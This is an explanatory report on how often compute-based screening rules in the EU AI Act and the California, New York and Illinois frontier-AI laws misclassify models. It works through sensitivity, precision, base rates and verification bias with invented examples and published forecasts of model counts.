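# Error rates of screening rules that sort AI systems into regulated tiers

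## The tiers, the rules that assign them, and the vocabulary of screening

Several laws on advanced artificial intelligence sort AI models into tiers, legal categories that each carry their own duties. The developer of a lower-tier model may have to provide some documentation or nothing, while the developer of an upper-tier model must assess severe risks, plan for them and report incidents to a public authority. Legislators chose to assign models to tiers with a screening rule, a quick test based on one or two easily checked facts, chiefly the amount of computing used in training. Having officials examine every model first would take expert testers, access to the model and a good deal of time. Doctors screen for disease similarly, with a cheap test for everyone and an expensive one for a few, and medicine's settled vocabulary for the mistakes such tests make carries over to AI law with little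 change.

### Training compute

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or fragments of words), compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make later predictions slightly better. Each addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP the developer uses to train it.

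FLOP in this sense measures an amount of computation, not its speed. Specialists also confuse the two. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes FLOPs as operations per second. The distinction matters because a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP treats models alike however long their training takes. A cluster that sustains 4 × 10^19 operations per second reaches the threshold in about 29 days, and a cluster a tenth as fast reaches it in about 290.

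For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, engineers usually estimate the total as

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token. In the forward pass, when the model processes the token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and on the signals between the layers. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, which adds about 4 operations to the first 2.

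Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The same formula shows how large a model must be to reach the legal thresholds. With 20 trillion training tokens, a dense model reaches 10^23 FLOP at about 0.8 billion parameters, 10^25 at about 83 billion and 10^26 at about 830 billion.

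Many newer models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, and only that fraction belongs in the formula. For a model that has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP. For a dense model of the same size trained on the same data, it gives 1.2 × 10^26. Using the total parameter count can therefore put a mixture-of-experts model on the wrong side of one or even two compute thresholds. The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas some laws count later stages as well.

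### The rules and what they demand

Four enacted laws use training compute to sort general-purpose models or their developers: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two were in force in early December 2026, and the other two were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Tier | Test | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
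| EU AI Act | General-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (an indication) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | The same, plus notice to the Commission, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports | Same dates |
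| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | The same, plus a published safety framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same two tiers | The same two tests | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
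| Illinois SB 315 | The same two tiers | The same two tests | As in New York; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The lower of the two European thresholds has the weaker legal footing. It comes from guidelines of July 2025, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page describes as the Commission's reading of the Act, not legally binding but a guide to enforcement. The draft set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP, and the final version raised it to 10^23. The law firm Freshfields points out that even the final figure is only indicative. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and a broadly competent model below the figure may be general-purpose. Providers in this tier must produce the three kinds of paperwork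 listed in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. According to the guidelines (European Commission, 2025), providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 51 of the Act sets the upper line at 10^25 FLOP. The legal category depends on "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute above the line only creates a presumption that a model has them. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains. The Commission can also designate a smaller model directly, which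 CSIS counts among the main differences from the American laws. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, postponing deadlines for some AI systems. The 10^25 threshold still applied in October, when *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) compared it with the American thresholds. The Commission can change the EU threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act itself. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the Commission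 had not committed to one. The Act also sorts finished AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, by intended use (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

The American thresholds are more rigid. The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer cannot exempt a model above that threshold by showing that it is weak, nor can an official designate a capable model below it. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can adopt an update.

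A second test applies to the company instead of the model. The heaviest duties fall on a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Suppose a company with revenue of $300 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It must publish a short report when it releases the model, including the intended uses, the languages and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It need not publish a safety framework or summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, it would not face the penalties for failing to publish or report, which apply only to large frontier developers and run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

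New York did not adopt this design until it amended its law in March 2026. The first version had a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The amendment removed both, the Center for Data Innovation reports. It also added California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's definitions almost word for word, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The main addition in the Illinois law is a yearly compliance audit, which a large developer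 must hire an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer to carry out.

The 10^26 threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, when no model on the market had exceeded it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three states kept the threshold, and a draft bill in the House of Representatives would write it into federal law.

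At about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B falls between the two upper thresholds. Based on compute alone, European law presumes that it poses systemic risk. In California, New York and Illinois, it is not a frontier model, regardless of Meta's revenue, which is far above $500 million.

### Caught, missed, wrongly flagged, rightly ignored

A screening rule is judged against its target class, the set of models that the upper tier is meant to contain, whether or not the rule puts them there. The target class must be defined independently of the rule. If a regulator defines it as "models above 10^26 FLOP", a threshold at 10^26 FLOP is correct by definition, and its error rate of zero is uninformative. If the target class is instead "models that can give expert-level help in building a biological weapon", the threshold can miss models that belong to the class or capture models that don't. Every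 model then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it belongs to the target class and whether the rule places it in the upper tier.

| | Model belongs to the target class | Model does not belong |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule puts it in the upper tier** | Caught | Wrongly flagged (false alarm) |
| **Rule leaves it out** | Missed (miss) | Rightly ignored |

The rule catches a model above the compute threshold that can help a weapon-maker. A distilled model may give the same help with a hundredth of the compute, and the rule misses it. If a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a model that turns out mediocre and useless to a weapon-maker, the rule raises a false alarm. The rule correctly excludes a small model that sorts a company's invoices, along with nearly all other models.

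Misses and false alarms can occur even when everyone follows the law, because what the rule measures differs from what its makers cared about. The developer of the distilled model has broken no rule by staying silent, and the regulator who sends the mediocre model's developer a reminder has applied the statute correctly. Errors caused by a developer miscounting or hiding compute are different, because the rule would have classified the model correctly using the true figure. Audits and inspections help against such misreporting but do not correct a misplaced threshold.

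California's legislators considered both false alarms and misses in SB 53. Its findings include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a concern about false alarms. The legislators also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation, but they knowingly left this concern about misses for later. Under the European Act, rebuttal can correct a false alarm, and designation can correct a miss if someone notices the model.

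Four terms describe how the cells fill up.

**Sensitivity** is the share of the target class that the rule catches. Models outside that class do not affect it. A rule with high sensitivity misses few dangerous models.

**Specificity** is the share of models outside the target class that the rule keeps out of the upper tier. A rule with high specificity burdens few developers of harmless models. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much on its own, because a law that puts every model in the upper tier has perfect sensitivity, and a law that puts none there has perfect specificity.

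**Precision** is the share of flagged models that belong to the target class. People often confuse it with sensitivity, the share of models in the target class that are flagged, because both fractions have the number of correctly flagged models as the numerator. If the target class is dangerous models, a legislator afraid of a catastrophe will ask about sensitivity, to learn how many of them the rule catches. A company that has just been told to produce a safety framework is more likely to ask about precision, to learn how many of the flagged models are dangerous.

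**Base rate** is the share of all screened models that belong to the target class. It is a property of the screened models rather than of the rule, and precision depends heavily on it. When dangerous models are rare, even a rule that seldom flags a harmless model may flag more harmless models than dangerous ones, because there are so many more harmless models.

The base rate also depends on which models count as screened, and a careless or partisan analyst can distort the results through that choice. If the analyst adds a hundred thousand hobbyists' models, all far below any legal line and rightly ignored, specificity rises towards 100 percent and the base rate falls towards zero, although the law treats no model differently. Sensitivity and precision do not change, because neither fraction includes the rightly ignored models. The first thing to check about a claim of specificity is therefore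 the list of models behind it. One fairly natural list is the general-purpose models, which make up the EU's lower tier.

The American laws screen twice, by compute and by revenue, so measuring their error rates requires a further choice. To judge the 10^26 line by itself, one should count every model above it as flagged. To judge the whole rule for the heaviest duties, one should count only those whose developers also exceed $500 million in revenue. The second group is a subset of the first, so adding the revenue test cannot raise sensitivity or lower specificity. The effect on precision depends on whether small companies' models above the line are more or less likely to be dangerous than large companies' models.

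Filling in the cells requires a reference standard, a more accurate but more expensive measurement used to check the quick test. Radiologists can check a mammogram against a biopsy. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is a thorough evaluation of dangerous capabilities, in which specialists with full access try to get the model to do what the law is meant to prevent. This evaluation can also be wrong. If testers fail to elicit a dangerous ability that the model has, they will record the model as harmless, and if the rule had flagged it, that correct flag will be counted as a false alarm.

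## Deciding which models a rule ought to catch

Whoever writes the rule decides which models it ought to catch. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) list five questions for legislators: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric picks those models out, at what value the duties should begin, and what the duties should be. The statutes define the metric and its value exactly but are vaguer about the target models, and every error rate depends on which models are the target.

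*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, advises legislators to match the threshold to the purpose of the law. A law meant to spare start-ups can use headcount or revenue. A law to prevent misuse can use the results of capability tests, and one to prevent large-scale disruption can use the number of people or firms that rely on a model. Training compute measures none of these directly, so a legislator who uses it has to say what it stands in for.

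### Three candidate targets

Article 3(64) of the European Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models of the day. A model therefore drops out of the class when rivals overtake it, even though it is as useful to a weapon-maker as before. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note that the EU has not settled whether the aim is to learn early what is coming or to cover every model above a fixed level of ability. They recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because a fixed level of ability becomes harder to track as training grows more efficient. They would also raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the lower figure includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

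A danger target is the set of models that reach a fixed pass mark on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests tasks in biology, cyberattack or autonomy (acting for long stretches without human help). The set grows each year as models improve. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that capability is a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to assess than risk itself. They argue that a threshold would ideally be defined in terms of risk, for instance by limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Such estimates are still too unreliable to decide cases, so they would use the estimates mainly to help set the pass marks.

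A harm target is the closest to what the public cares about: it covers models that cause serious harm or nearly do. Nobody can apply it in time, because the harm comes after release. The records are also likely to be incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence of low compliance even where the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Successful regulation also distorts the count. If a developer does the risk assessment that the upper tier demands, finds a flaw and fixes it, the model harms no one and is counted as a false alarm, unless someone records the flaw as a near miss.

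### One line, ten models

Ten invented models show how much the choice matters. The line is at 10^26 FLOP, and models A to D are above it.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Matches the frontier | Passes a danger evaluation | Serious harm or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No |
| D | 1.5 × 10^26 | No | No | No |
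| E | 8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| G | 3 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| H | 1 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| I | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| J | 5 × 10^23 | No | No | No |

Model C performs well across many tasks, but its developer kept biology and hacking material out of its training data. Model D was expensive and performed worse than expected. Model E reached the frontier through efficient training. Model H is mediocre at most tasks but very good at finding flaws in software. Model I has no unusual ability, but thousands of firms built it into their products because it was cheap, and in one hospital it got doses wrong.

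| Target | Models in the class | Caught | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A, B, C, E | A, B, C | 3/4 = 75% | 5/6 = 83% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Danger | A, B, E, F, H | A, B | 2/5 = 40% | 3/5 = 60% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Harm | B, F, I | B | 1/3 = 33% | 4/7 = 57% | 1/4 = 25% |

The law flags the same four models in every row. A defender of the law could still report that it catches three quarters of its targets, and a critic that it catches a third, even if they agreed on all the facts. Because the set is so small, one model shifts sensitivity by 20 to 33 percentage points. The percentages therefore only illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates for real models.

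Under the harm target, the rule should catch Model I, but any compute threshold that did so would have to be below 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would flag nine of the ten models. A test of how many people depend on a model would fit that kind of harm better, though its result would be available later.

### How the reference standard errs

The danger target is the most practical of the three for checking a rule, because testers can apply it before anyone is hurt. But its results depend on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability by writing better prompts, giving it tools, or training it further on the task. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 5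 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler therefore want evaluators to apply such enhancements themselves rather than examine only the plain version.

A model's ability also depends partly on how it is deployed. Benchmark scores vary with the prompt, the scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) and the amount of computing the model may use while it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computing at the time of use could lift a model from below a legal threshold for training computing to the level of models above it. However, performance levels off unless engineers do substantial work to exploit the extra computing. A finding that a model cannot do a task therefore holds for the tools, amount of computing and number of attempts it was given, and a regulator comparing two models should know whether these were the same for both.

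Weak testing distorts the error rates differently depending on which dangerous models it misses. Suppose 20 of 200 models are above the line, and 12 of those 20 and 18 of the other 180 are dangerous. The rule's true sensitivity is 12/30, or 40 percent, and its precision is 12/20, or 60 percent. If testers detect only two thirds of the dangerous models on each side, they find 8 above the line and 12 below. Sensitivity still appears to be 40 percent, but precision appears to be only 40 percent, and companies above the line will complain of more false alarms than there are. If testers detect all 12 above the line but only half of those below, because they have less time for small models, sensitivity appears to be 12/21, or 57 percent.

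### Verification bias

When a screening rule misses a model it should have caught, the miss is recorded only if someone tests that model. Untested misses distort the rule's measured error rate, a problem medical statisticians call verification bias. In medicine, it arises when patients who test positive on a quick test get a thorough examination and most of the others don't. Laws that sort AI models by compute create the same pattern because they require risk assessments mainly from developers in the upper tier.

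With the same 200 models, let perfect testers examine all 20 above the line and a random share of the 180 below it.

| Models tested below the line | Misses found, on average | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All 180 | 18 | 12/30 = 40% |
| 90 | 9 | 12/21 = 57% |
| 30 | 3 | 12/15 = 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 12/13 = 92% |
| None | 0 | 12/12 = 100% |

The rule is equally bad in every row, and it looks better the less anyone checks it. In general, if *s* is the true sensitivity and *r* is the rate of testing below the line divided by the rate above it, then

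apparent sensitivity = *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)).

With *s* = 0.4 and *r* = 1/6, this gives 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. The specificity estimate errs in the opposite direction. The rule leaves alone 162 of the 170 harmless models, or 95 percent, but only 27 of the 35 harmless models tested in the 30-model row, or 77 percent. Precision stays at 60 percent throughout because the testers have examined every flagged model.

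An analyst who knows the testing rates can correct the bias. If testers check a random sixth of the models below the line and find 3 dangerous ones, the whole group should contain about 18, which brings the sensitivity estimate back to 40 percent. The correction is imprecise with so few cases. A sample that happened to contain 1 dangerous model would give 67 percent, and one with 5 would give 29 percent. The correction fails altogether if the testers picked the 30 models because they looked alarming. If they found 9 dangerous ones that way, multiplying by six would give 54 misses when only 18 exist, and a sensitivity of 18 percent.

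Public data on capability already has a similar problem. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into a single score. According to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it prioritizes evaluating frontier models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier. Compute figures, by contrast, are scarce for closed models, especially recent ones. An analyst needs both the score and the compute figure to put a model in one of the four cells, but many models have only one.

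### How closely compute tracks capability

Epoch's index makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks to the equation

expected score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the difficulty of the benchmark, α the steepness with which scores rise on that benchmark, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. Compute plays no part in the fit, so any relation between compute and capability is a finding and not an assumption.

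They found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To measure the slope, they compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models in the same generation share a training recipe. On average, a tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units of capability, ranging from 0.28 to 0.46 across the generations. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year from all causes, so a tenfold increase in compute equaled roughly eight months of progress at the frontier.

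The index is a good measure of general ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models between the index and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' answers. This supports using the index for the frontier target. It is less suitable for the danger target because, as Epoch AI warns, a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch publishes a separate index for cyber ability.

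Even if capability rises steeply with compute, compute makes a poor screening rule when models with similar compute vary widely in capability. The fullest evidence on this variation comes from *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), which covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It compares their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. But compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Adding the release period and the developer brought the share to 53 percent, and the rest came from differences between individual models.

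Mertens and colleagues also express that remaining difference in terms of compute. Among the main developers, after controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. If that gap holds near the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a model at the 90th percentile trained with 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP would score about as well as one at the 10th percentile trained with 10^26. On a hard mathematics benchmark, the gap was 186-fold.

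The 809 models behind these figures are mostly open-weight (anyone can download their parameters). Many share a base model with others in the sample, so they have the same compute figure and differ only in later training. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have led the field since late 2024. The compute figures for several large closed models are rough outside estimates, but the main findings hold without those models.

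Mertens and colleagues report a much higher number for the frontier, where they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to scale. That figure explains the top scorer's large lead over a small model. A regulator needs to know whether compute separates the models on either side of a threshold, and the same data are less encouraging on that question. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute added only 0.47 to the log-odds, compared with 1.10 among the smaller half.

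Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, also found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, stay near chance below 10^24 FLOP and then rise by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On competition mathematics the rise was about 17 points, but the trend was much noisier. Part of any such trend reflects release date. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main capability factor. Later models also tend to be larger, so the two explanations overlap. Compute was known for only 58 models in that study.

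How well compute works as a proxy therefore depends on the target. Erben and colleagues conclude that compute predicts average performance over many tasks, though only weakly once later training is taken into account, and that it does not reliably predict performance on a single task. The frontier target is an average over many tasks. An evaluation of whether a model can help with a biological weapon is closer to a single task, and the harm target also depends on users, safeguards and luck.

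### Hooker's argument and the reply

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She disputes the inference from compute to risk. Better data, further training, new architectures and extra computing at the time of use all raise ability without a matching rise in training compute. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, which outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Parameters are only one factor in training compute, however, so training a small model on more text narrows the compute gap. Researchers have also predicted poorly which abilities appear at which scale. She argues that no one has justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number, and some harms that grow with scale, such as toxic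 output and the leaking of private data, already appear far below both.

The link between capability and risk is no stronger. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a shorter version for policymakers, points out that compute does not account for the content of the training data, the safety work or the setting in which people use the model. Cohere builds language models and has an interest in how the law sorts them, but the spread that Mertens and colleagues later measured supports the doubt about whether compute predicts capability. Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one set at a percentile of each year's models, and would use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. A percentile suits the frontier target but fits the danger target poorly, because if half of a year's new models could help a weapon-maker, a threshold at the top tenth would miss most of them.

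Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, as does prediction error with capability and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and compute were related to risk only through these links, compute and risk would correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. They reply that a first filter needs only a usable correlation, since the models it flags are then examined more closely. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until public agencies can evaluate models well, and that where companies only have to register, a false alarm means some paperwork.

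How useful a correlation is depends on where the compute threshold is set. Suppose that capability and the logarithm of compute both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, which is close to what the 32 percent figure from Mertens and colleagues implies, and that the target is the most capable tenth of models. A threshold that flags the top tenth by compute then catches about 39 percent of those target models. Even with a correlation of 0.9, it would catch only about 69 percent. At a correlation of 0.6, a lower threshold that flags the top 30 percent catches about 74 percent, but three of every four flagged models are false alarms. A modest correlation can therefore support a first filter if the threshold is low and the next step takes few resources.

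The defence of compute as a first filter also works better for false alarms than for misses, because closer examination can clear a harmless model that was flagged, but a dangerous model that the filter let through is never examined. The European power to designate models the filter missed is a partial remedy. The American laws include no such power, so there the defence depends on how few dangerous models lie below 10^26 FLOP, and verification bias hides how many there are.

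## Estimating the base rate and calculating error rates

To calculate a rule's error rates, an analyst needs to know how many models the rule screens, how many of those belong to the target class, how many the rule flags, and how many it flags correctly. The arithmetic is simple, but finding the numbers is harder because the total depends on whose list of models the analyst uses, and developers keep most of their compute figures secret.

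### Choosing the denominator

The widest list is everything on public repositories such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. It has millions of entries, most of them small models or lightly altered copies of other people's. The calculations here use 2 million as a round figure.

Epoch AI keeps a much shorter list, its database of notable models. A model qualifies if it advanced the state of the art, collected more than 1,000 citations, had more than a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars to develop or mattered historically. The database had 1,011 rows in May 2026, according to the *Data Dictionary* of a project that analyses it. The rows go back to 1950, so a rule tested on this list is counted as correct for not flagging some very early programs.

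The analyst can also limit the count to models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly those that European law treats as general-purpose. In its first count, Epoch AI confirmed 81 such models and found another 86 that might qualify. By May 2025 there were at least 324, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Only 156 of them met the notability test, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate.

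Suppose all three lists contain the same 20 models in the target class, and a compute threshold flags 30 models, 12 of them correctly. The other 18 are false alarms.

| List | Models | Base rate | Sensitivity | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^23 FLOP | 324 | 6.2% | 60% | 40% | 94.1% |
| Notable models | 1,011 | 2.0% | 60% | 40% | 98.2% |
| Public repositories | 2,000,000 | 0.001% | 60% | 40% | 99.999% |

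Only the base rate and specificity change with the length of the list. The rule wrongly flags one in about 111,000 harmless models on the longest list and one in 17 on the shortest. The second figure is more useful because the shortest list leaves out models that were never serious candidates for the upper tier, such as a hobbyist's spam filter.

Sensitivity stays at 60 percent only because all 20 dangerous models appear on every list. A longer list can include dangerous models that a shorter one omits. If the repositories hold five more dangerous models, such as specialist biology models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, the rule misses all five and its sensitivity drops to 12/25, or 48 percent. A list of notable models would probably also omit a little-used model with no published paper. The analyst should therefore pick the shortest list that could contain the whole target class.

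### How many models are above the lines

The most detailed public list of models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025. Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from companies with enough hardware to train such models, then searched leaderboards for others that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to exceed the threshold. It ended up with 33 models, plus 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. Only nine of the 33 have a high-precision estimate. For eight of the others, Epoch gives no number, only its reasons for thinking that the model is large, such as its performance and the hardware its developer owned.

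Two models on that list, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above the American line of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) reported in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that outside analysts in October 2025 still put only a few models above 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

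Less public data is available for 2026. Epoch AI's general summary lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training*, cites an October New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that half of the models Epoch tracks have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

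Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that a few used far less. IT之家, a Chinese news outlet, reported his remarks in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He gave no figures for individual models, but a developer knows its own totals, so his statement outweighs any outside estimate.

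European law provides for a better count. Article 52(6) of the AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the Commission to publish and keep current a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Even a complete list would differ slightly from the number of models above 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can designate models below that threshold and providers can successfully rebut the classification of models above it.

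### Two forecasts, and how 2026 compares

Epoch's forecast of May 2025 starts from the largest training run of each year. Its researchers estimate the run's compute by multiplying the money invested in the computing cluster, the operations per second that a dollar buys, and the length of the run. On past trends, this compute grows 4.6-fold a year. They then take the distribution of training compute among notable models from 2010 to 2024, expressed as fractions of the largest run, and adjust it to match the number of models they expect near the top. They also project how many notable models will appear each year; the number with known compute has grown by 18 percent annually. Finally, they draw the projected number of models at random from the adjusted distribution and count those above each compute threshold.

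| Start of year | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP, median | Conservative to aggressive scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

In the conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters already under construction. In the aggressive scenario, investment in the largest cluster reaches about $1 trillion by 2030, and many more developers train models near the frontier. The forecast counts separate training runs rather than products, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, count as one model. The numbers would be higher under a law that treats each variant as a new model.

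Epoch tested a simplified version of the method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by an average of five models across four compute thresholds. An error of five is reasonable when the count is in the dozens, but it is half the total when the count is ten.

The other detailed forecast, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), came out about a month earlier. It modelled how each year's releases would be distributed across training compute and counted those above each compute threshold. It forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25 (both 90 percent confidence intervals). Epoch's median of 80 for the start of 2028 is consistent with this. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts rely mainly on Epoch's database of notable models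 and would share any gaps in it.

To go from 10 models to 30 in 2026, the industry would have had to release about 20 above 10^26 FLOP that year. Public sources confirm only a handful in total, and McCandlish's statement rules out most of one leading developer's models. The largest runs also seem to have grown more slowly than Epoch assumed. Growing 4.6-fold a year from Grok 3's 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025, they would have reached about 6 × 10^27 by October 2026, but the largest publicly known figure by then was nearly 10^27. Grok 3 may have been ahead of the trend, and some company may have kept a larger run secret. The known cases fit the conservative scenario of about 10 models better than the median of 30, but too many estimates are missing to exclude either.

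Critics often cite the higher figures as evidence of a growing burden. The Center for Data Innovation, for example, warned in August that a threshold meant for a handful of systems would soon cover a couple of hundred. Neither forecast estimates how many of the flagged models will be dangerous, so the forecasts alone are not enough to calculate error rates.

### The calculation in full

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 screened models, close to the size of Epoch's notable list, thorough evaluations place 20 in the target class. The rule flags 30 models, of which 12 are in the target class. It therefore wrongly flags 18 models, misses 8, and correctly leaves 962 unflagged.

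| | In the target class | Outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Not flagged** | 8 | 962 | 970 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- Base rate: 20/1,000 = 2%
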